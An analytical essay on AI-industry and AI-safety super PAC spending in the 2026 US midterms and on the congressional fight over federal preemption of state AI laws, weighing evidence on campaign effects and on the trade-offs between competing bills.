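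## Election spending and its effects

Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Manny Rutinel each helped write a state AI law, and all three ran for Congress in 2026. Wiener and Rutinel won. Bores lost his primary after two rival networks of super PACs spent more than $20 million on it. One network supported him because it wanted stricter AI regulation, and the other opposed him because it wanted less regulation.

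Election spending could change AI policy in three ways. It could affect who wins seats in the legislature or buy access to legislators. It could also frighten or reassure sitting legislators, who see what happens to other candidates. A group can fail at one of these and succeed at another. For example, money spent on a candidate who was certain to win can't have changed the result, but the winner may still agree to meet the donor.

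### Research on votes, access and lobbying

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends canvassers or leaflets to randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare those voters' choices with those of similar voters who weren't contacted. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it faded. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

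Few of these experiments tested television advertising, which super PACs often buy. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. Advertising did change votes, and its effect was much larger for lower offices than for the presidency. An estimate of zero is therefore probably too low for a House race with heavy advertising. But both studies suggest that spending has the most effect when voters know little about the candidates.

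*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of them campaign donors. The organisation told a randomly chosen share of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available in 12.5% of the offices that expected donors and 2.4% of those that expected constituents. These percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one. The experiment did not measure what officials did for the donors after the meetings.

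For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly selected issues in Washington, then followed the issues for about four years to see the final outcomes. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten. The side that had given more in campaign contributions won only about half the time. The side with more high-level government officials among its allies won about three-quarters of the time.

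Money could still matter despite these results. Rich organisations often fought on both sides of an issue, and existing policy may already reflect the rich side's earlier wins. Spending can also keep an issue from coming up, in which case the sample would not include it. The importance of powerful allies is even a reason to spend on elections, because elections determine who the powerful officials are.

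In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan model an interest group that wins a politician's support by threatening to fund her opponent. If she gives in, the group doesn't have to fund the opponent, so its recorded spending understates its influence.

Suppose a House member thinks that supporting a strict AI bill carries a 5% risk of an expensive campaign against her, and that the campaign would lower her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Supporting the bill then lowers her chance by half a point on average. If she expects that opposing it would anger voters and lower her chance by a full point, she will support it. A group that wants to deter her must raise her estimate of the risk or the damage, and defeating a well-known legislator could raise both.

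### How much the AI groups spent

Public First, which wants stricter regulation, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and a single national framework, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Together these come to more than $117 million, but other press totals are much lower. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico, said supporters of regulation spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million, a total of $72.3 million.

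The totals differ partly because they cover different spending. White counted spending for or against candidates for Congress, using federal filings up to 3 November. Her total excludes the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race and any spending that did not name a federal candidate. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and about $10 million on the general election. That leaves almost $17 million of its $54 million, which may have paid for state races, issue advertising and staff. Some of its spending is hard to trace because it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules, according to the summary of an Intercept investigation in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super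 PAC* (2026).

Both networks concentrated on primaries, and Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on those races. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The research on persuasion suggests this was sensible, and Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. But critics of the industry think the groups pulled back because AI had become so unpopular.

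These were large sums for a single issue, though not for the election as a whole. The crypto industry's super PACs spent about $170 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### What a win rate can show

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%). Leading the Future's candidates won at least 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided when NDTV Profit counted, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

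We can't judge the effect of money from a win rate unless we know each candidate's chance of winning without the money. Suppose a group backs 48 candidates. Without its help, 40 favourites would each have a 97% chance of winning, and eight candidates in difficult races would each have a 40% chance. On average, 42 of the 48 would win even if the group's spending had no effect.

| | Candidates | Chance without the money | Expected wins |
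|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 40 | 97% | 38.8 |
| Difficult races | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Total | 48 | | 42.0 |

This group could expect 42 wins if it spent nothing, so 41 wins would be slightly worse than expected, even though that is an 85% win rate. If another group backs 17 candidates with even chances and 10 of them win, that is better than the expected 8.5, although its win rate is only 59%.

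The second group's win total is also weak evidence that its spending worked, because luck alone would typically move the total by about two wins in either direction. If its $63 million had raised every candidate's chance of winning by 5 points, the group would have gained 0.85 of a seat on average, which is too small a gain to detect in one election. Each extra seat would then have cost about $74 million. If the increase had been 20 points, each would have cost about $19 million. The published win rates are compatible with either figure because the candidates' true chances are unknown.

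The win rate of Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future imitated, depended heavily on which races it chose. A spokesman claimed it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races, about what chance would give. Around half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

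### Alex Bores in New York

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some reports give a total of $27 million instead of $23 million, probably because they include other groups that supported Bores.

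Money alone can't explain Bores's defeat. Leading the Future opposed him and could claim a victory, but his supporters outspent it by almost two to one. Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start. If Bores had only a one-in-four chance before either network got involved, he was likely to lose even without their spending. Polls from before and after the first advertisements might show whether the attacks hurt him, though they would also reflect spending on his behalf.

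The industry gained little from Lasher's win. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and neither network had spent much to elect him. Fortune (2026) reported that on election night he told the two big AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Still, Bores, who had negotiated a frontier AI law himself, lost the race, and other state legislators may have noticed what happened to him.

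Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an interest in finding something good in his defeat, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also observed that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. That visibility would be a poor result for a network that wanted legislators to leave AI alone.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

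Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that President Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, though some early counts put the total at $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

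Brad Carson, who leads Public First with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Graham lost despite the money spent to support her, but she might have lost by more without it. Much of it arrived in the last weeks, when she already looked likely to struggle. Groups that help candidates who are already in trouble will often back losers, even if their advertising works.

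Graham's support for data centres may not have cost her the seat either. Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Republicans also lost Senate races that year in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent little or nothing (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). We would learn more by comparing Graham with Republicans in equally conservative states who had kept their distance from the industry. If they lost as much support, the national mood would be enough to explain her defeat.

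### Where the money may have mattered

Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, in Colorado's 8th district. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans, a modest sum for a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats. During his primary, Rutinel had also received $977,000 from You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire but focused mainly on AI regulation. That money is more likely to have made a difference, because a national swing toward Democrats doesn't help one Democrat beat another for the nomination.

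Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener in California. He was already well known as a state senator, so he might have won without the money. Either way, his election puts an experienced author of AI laws in Congress.

Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is probably Public First's best claim to have changed who sits in Congress. The network spent $1.6 million on Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. She led by just over 1,000 votes on the first count, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The advertising decided the race if it persuaded just over 500 of her voters to choose her over her rival.

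Leading the Future may have had similar success in Texas. Its Republican arm helped three candidates win crowded primaries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It spent about $747,000 on one of the candidates, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. But in Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported, AI and crypto groups spent heavily in Democratic primaries and often lost.

Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that wants stronger regulation, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates: Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California. Both lost races that were still too close to call the morning after the election. The Democratic wave may explain Flint's defeat but not Gomez's.

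### AI, data centres and the Democratic wave

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and held the Senate by 56 to 44. A wave of that size would have elected many candidates who favour AI regulation even if no AI group had spent anything. The groups could take credit for the wave only if AI as an issue had helped cause it, and polls give very different impressions of whether it did.

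| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much did AI data centres affect your vote? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% named AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% named AI |

The exit poll was reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin. The October figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The last figure comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and Mills's source was Cygnal's founder, a Republican pollster. The answers are compatible because a voter can call data centres a major factor when asked about them and still care most about prices. Some of the worry about prices is also about data centres, since many people expect data centres to raise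 electricity bills. But 56% is a poor estimate of how many people would have voted differently if data centres had not been an issue.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so party mattered more to these voters than their opposition to data centres.

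Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation doesn't prove that the issue changed votes, because some people who had already turned against Trump may have come to dislike data centres after he praised them. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

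Voters opposed data centre development most clearly when they could decide the question directly. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The measures carried no party labels, and both Democratic and Republican areas voted for restrictions.

People can oppose data centres without being concerned about frontier AI. When the survey researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility bills and only 13% a broader distrust of AI and the industry. A legislator could satisfy most of these people with rules on water and electricity, without addressing dangerous models. Safety advocates could appeal to a wider unease, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. That unease does not yet amount to a demand for audits or incident reports.

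### Influence over members in office

Leading the Future's spending on safe seats makes more sense as an attempt to buy access. A super PAC can't coordinate with a candidate, but the candidate knows who paid for the advertisements. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who benefited from nearly $600,000 in spending, said after the election that federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. That is close to the network's position, though he may already have held that view.

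Other candidates the network supported were less aligned with its aims. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom it had helped in the race for governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. These examples are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's experiment, which showed that donating helps people get meetings with legislators, but not that it changes how legislators vote.

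Access is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass one, while 41 senators could block it. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election. If the network mainly wants to prevent strict regulation, it can succeed even after losing many races.

The network also tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety, according to Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. She is quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI because the money makes every race it enters about AI. If so, the threat of spending has deterred some members from taking a stand without the network having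 to target them.

The November results probably weakened the deterrent effect of pro-AI spending. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear that spending. Crypto's experience supports this view. After Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, the crypto group Fairshake took the credit, and its reputation grew. In 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* describes industry leaders trying to repair relations with Democrats afterwards. One critic was Senator Ruben Gallego, whom a crypto super PAC had supported with about $10 million two years earlier.

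### Counter-spending

Leicht warns that spending in support of AI safety prompts spending against it. Two networks that each want to prove their power will tend to fight over the same candidates, because each will target those the other supports. The responding network doesn't need to match the first one's spending, since a well-publicised attack can make the original donation a liability. His main example is the New York primary, where consultants and television stations earned millions and Lasher won anyway.

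People who defend Public First's spending argue that staying out would have been worse. If Leading the Future had beaten Bores unopposed, they say, every state legislator with an AI bill would have concluded that sponsoring one could end a career. By this argument, the $15 million was worth spending even though Bores lost, because it showed that legislators who took on the industry would have support. This is plausible, but it could justify almost any sum. The argument would be stronger if its defenders named an effect we could observe, such as more legislators sponsoring strict AI bills after June than before.

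Spending also stopped rising. After the Bores race, Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI staff, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. The backlash hurt the industry's side at least as much as the safety side. By October, OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leicht proposes many separate safety groups with different allies and messages, so that opponents have no single target and politicians of every persuasion can find a group they are willing to work with. Supporters of a single large network argue that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't win against unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so donors should back that coalition. Leicht thinks this overestimates what an extra million dollars achieves in a bitter race. He argues that donors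 should help more politicians find a way to talk about safety before trying to win elections for a few. Kalla and Broockman's results support him on general elections, but Foushee's narrow win suggests that spending on a well-chosen primary can be an exception.

### One party's cause

A safety movement that helps to elect mostly Democrats may lose the Republicans it needs. White found that, across both networks and the smaller groups, $50.2 million of AI money benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The election made the imbalance worse, because most Republicans whom either side had backed lost, according to Stan, who cited a count of the closest races. Republicans may now think that a safety group's support does them little good, and the new members with the most experience of AI law are Democrats.

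Public First has tried to avoid this. Carson is a former Democratic congressman and Stewart a Republican one, and the network has a separate arm for each party. It spent $960,000 on a Republican in an Alabama House primary. It also supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. In November, House members from both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

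The imbalance probably results more from political circumstances than from a deliberate plan. Trump has defended the industry and opposed most state regulation, so disagreeing with him hurts Republican candidates but not Democrats. Voters of the two parties disagree much less about data centres than their leaders do. If Republicans like Maloy keep sponsoring safety bills that a Republican president opposes, that will be good evidence that the issue is not yet partisan. It would be a bad sign if they stopped after primary challengers attacked them for taking money from Anthropic's allies.

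### Money from an AI company

Anthropic has given about $40 million to organisations with ties to Public First, according to ynet. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the network's non-profit from spending its gift on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC side. The condition formally separates the company from the campaigns, but a gift that pays for a non-profit's research and lobbying frees other donors to pay for advertisements.

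Critics see two dangers in this. The first is that voters who distrust the industry may distrust anyone it pays, and Lasher's speech showed how easily a candidate can treat the dispute as a quarrel between two rich companies. The second is that a group that depends on one developer may avoid asking for rules that would hurt that developer. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

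Defenders can point out that few other donors would have given similar sums to oppose Leading the Future, and that the rules Anthropic supports also apply to Anthropic. But a rule can apply to a company without requiring it to change much. Anthropic said SB 53, for example, would formalise what it already did. Public First could answer the charge by backing a measure that Anthropic opposes, such as a ban on companies choosing their own auditors, or by running advertisements against a candidate who sides with Anthropic on such a measure.

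## Coalitions and the fight over federal preemption

AI safety groups have few members, so even with rich donors they need allies to win in Congress. Since 2025, a very broad coalition of groups with different aims has demanded that Congress not override state AI laws. Congress has not yet done so, but the coalition's members disagree about what they would accept in exchange for dropping their opposition.

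### Why blocking takes less agreement

Groups can work together to block a bill for different or even conflicting reasons, as long as they agree that it is worse than what they have now. To pass a bill, they have to agree on one text, including any parts that help some of them at the expense of others. The invented numbers below show how three allies might value four outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

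| | State laws frozen, no federal rules | No new law | Federal audits with a broad freeze | Federal audits with floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety group** | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **Union** | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Child-safety group** | 0 | 40 | 15 | 50 |

All three would rather have no new law than a freeze without federal rules, so they will fight such a freeze together. Audits combined with a broad freeze would split them. The safety group would gain 40 points compared with no new law, while the union would lose 20 and the child-safety group 25, because states could no longer pass some of the laws those two want. All three would gain from audits with floor preemption, but they would have to get Congress to pass it.

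Congress's rules also make it easier to block a bill than to pass one. A bill normally has to get through committee, pass both chambers with 60 votes in the Senate, and win the president's signature. Opponents can stop it at any of these points.

### The ten-year freeze

In 2025, supporters of preemption got around the 60-vote requirement by putting a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The House had already passed a version. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed the Senate version, which would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI regulations, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, on an amendment by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

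The alliance against the freeze, which Leicht calls "almost impossibly broad", included child-safety groups, unions, AI safety groups and right-wing populists. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that states had led on privacy and online safety while Congress did little, and that nobody had shown that AI companies couldn't comply with state laws. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) called preemption a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for technology companies.

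Safety groups stood to lose two state measures. Governor Newsom did not sign California's SB 53 until that September, and New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting its governor's signature. A ten-year freeze could have made both unenforceable without requiring federal audits or incident reports in their place.

The safety groups' contribution to the result is much harder to judge. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, and would have done so without any one group's involvement. A group could have made more difference earlier by persuading the first few Republicans to oppose the freeze. Those senators' meeting records might show which groups they listened to. The margin also exaggerates how firm the opposition was, because senators who expect to lose a vote sometimes join the winning side. In September, Cruz said his idea was "not at all dead".

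### The defence bill and the president's order

Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill (the NDAA), which Congress almost always passes. A group of 280 state lawmakers, including 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans, wrote to oppose the plan, according to *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is a Washington advocacy group led by Brad Carson, who also helps to lead the Public First network. Faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent letters too. In December, negotiators left preemption out of the bill, and ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credited a movement that the "rushed attempt" had provoked.

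President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. Butler argued that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, and Trump did not claim to repeal any with this one. But the order gave states reason to fear lawsuits and lost funding, and the coalition could not stop it by winning over senators.

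In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Butler's organisation replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Supporters of preemption have also formed a coalition. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and other free-market groups, including Americans for Tax Reform and the Abundance Institute, asked Congress for a temporary federal framework to override state laws. They argued that it would support innovation, competition and national security while Congress worked on a lasting one.

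### Offers to some of the allies

By March 2026, Republicans were offering some of the coalition's members what they wanted. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also called for protection for children, limits on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and measures on energy costs. Blackburn, who had led the Senate's rejection of the freeze, wrote a bill that combined preemption with similar protections. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the bill's supporters presented it as a law for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

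By June she was negotiating with the White House over a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Her spokesperson said the package would not preempt all laws on AI or child safety. In the table above, the child-safety group values a freeze alone at 0 and no new law at 40. If it valued the Kids Online Safety Act at 45, it would do better with a freeze that included the act than with no new law.

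The White House framework offered safety groups much less than it offered their allies, since it opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. The safety groups therefore depended on their allies to turn down a tempting offer. In June 2026, two House members made an offer that appealed to the safety groups instead.

### The June draft

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, for public comment before they introduce a bill. Two more members of each party joined them. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

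The draft would have made much of what is in state frontier AI laws federal law and gone further. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, while IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million.

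In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on fraud or discrimination. The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this was the best federal plan for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed. He argues that a serious danger would probably call for federal regulation, and that an agency needs years to build the expertise for it. He gives audits as an example. Illinois requires them, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and he expects auditors to compete for business by causing as little trouble as possible. CAISI could have licensed auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

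Yet he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. No federal preemption law has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so its exact scope was unclear. Courts often look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By similar reasoning, a state rule about chatbots and children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

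Bullock worried even more about AI laws that states had not yet written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass them, and a freeze would have blocked new state laws on AI development until 2029 while models became more capable.

### The campaign against it

ARI began advertising in Massachusetts days before the draft came out. Carson called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". His main reason, according to ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, is that states have protected families for two decades while Congress has stalled. ARI and groups such as Public Citizen, Encode and Massachusetts Indivisible had already collected thousands of petitions from the state's voters. On 17 June a coalition of Massachusetts groups wrote to Trahan asking her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation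 plan* (2026).

The day before, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption clause, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had failed after pressure from the White House. They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

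They also wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is a fair complaint about laws on copyright or workplace discrimination, for which the draft offered little replacement. It is wrong about frontier safety, where the federal duties would have been stricter than state law in several respects.

More than 100 organisations signed a separate letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, the Writers Guild of America West, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. They argued that a state can't separate how a model behaves from how a company builds it. If a law forbids an AI system to help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to train the model to refuse,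 so the company can claim that the law regulates development. Even a weak claim could deter enforcement, because a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation.

These organisations supported giving CAISI power to write audit rules, but thought Congress should do so without preempting state law. They asked for "a strong federal floor", which would be better for them than the draft, but they did not say what would persuade Republicans to vote for it.

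The draft had supporters in the software industry, including the trade groups BSA and ITI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Public First had supported the primary campaign of one co-chair, Valerie Foushee. Her opposition is weak evidence that the money influenced her, since the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had also criticised the preemption.

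### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into 11 bills and considerably narrowed its preemption of state law. They introduced the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

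The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to challenge it in court. Developers would also benefit because officials could not restrict a model on those grounds by any other means, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 out of use that summer.

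ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* sets out what the group still disliked:

- Preemption would begin at once, although the market for outside auditors would take years to build.
- The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the new bill's had no end date.
- Developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of a risky model justified releasing it.
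- Employees would have no protected way to report violations.

The new bill is a step backwards for whistleblowers, who had some protection in the June draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but doesn't stop a company from firing an employee who does so.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June preemption, endorsed the bill in August, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI also had concerns about the draft. After what she called substantial engagement by the sponsors, she described the new bill in Capitol Releases as "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

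The narrower clause protected many of the state laws that the safety groups' allies cared about but still blocked new state rules on catastrophic risk. Unions and children's groups had more to lose from preemption in June, but by July the safety groups had the stronger reason to object.

### The rewrite after the election

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would remain in force.

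| | June draft | July bill | November rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws that would give way** | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| **Outside checks** | Audits every six months | Yearly audits for large developers, plus continuing review for the very largest | Adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement |
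| **Republican sponsors** | Three | The same three | Obernolte had not agreed to the changes |

The last column's details on audits and Obernolte come from a Politico report that Lau and colleagues relayed. Trahan added the rules on recursive self-improvement soon after METR published its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Technical input may therefore have changed the bill within weeks. Drafts from October would show whether she had already planned the change.

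At the start of December, the bill was still far from becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package. Instead, Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends in early January, so she would probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

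She now needs Republicans, much as Obernolte once needed a Democrat. Four Republican senators could be enough to pass the bill, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members.

Floor preemption also removes most of what industry wanted from a federal law, because companies could still face different rules in California and New York. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed boost to AI adoption. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in December that the real question was whether companies would get "a harmonized national approach"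 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Courts might also struggle to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal law. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But if the federal law required an audit every year by an auditor the company chose, and a state required one every two years by an auditor the state chose, either could be more protective.

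### Whether safety groups should have taken the deal

Leicht thinks the leading safety groups lost a lot by rejecting the June draft so forcefully, though he does not call their strategy unreasonable. He argues that they had joined a coalition that was good at stopping things, and that most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier AI, so the safety groups could not accept a trade that might have made AI safer. He also worries that other politicians will now expect any new proposal to bring "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway.

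ARI's strategy made sense if better terms were likely to come later, and there was reason to expect them. In a survey Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. States were still passing laws, as Connecticut did in 2026 despite the trade association's request for a veto.

The choice depends on how likely the better terms were. Take the safety group in the first table, which values the June deal at 60, a better law at 100 and no law at 20. Suppose that waiting costs it 10, because developers remain unregulated in the meantime. If *p* is the chance of eventually getting the better law, waiting pays when:

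100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) − 10 > 60, so 80*p* > 50, and *p* > 62.5%

A group that thought it had an even chance of getting a better law should therefore have accepted the June deal, since waiting would have been worth only 50 on average. But the threshold depends heavily on how good the deal was and how dangerous waiting was.

| Value of the June deal | Chance needed if waiting costs 10 | Chance needed if waiting costs 30 |
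|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 25% |

Bullock considered the draft worse than no law, so he would value it below 20. If he valued it at 10, he would have been right to reject it even with no chance of a better one, as long as waiting did not lower the value of the outcome by more than 10. Leicht saw real safety gains in the draft and might value it closer to 60. So much of their disagreement is about how much future state laws would have achieved. But Bullock also thought the situation was urgent, and he wanted critics to help fix the draft or propose a serious alternative.

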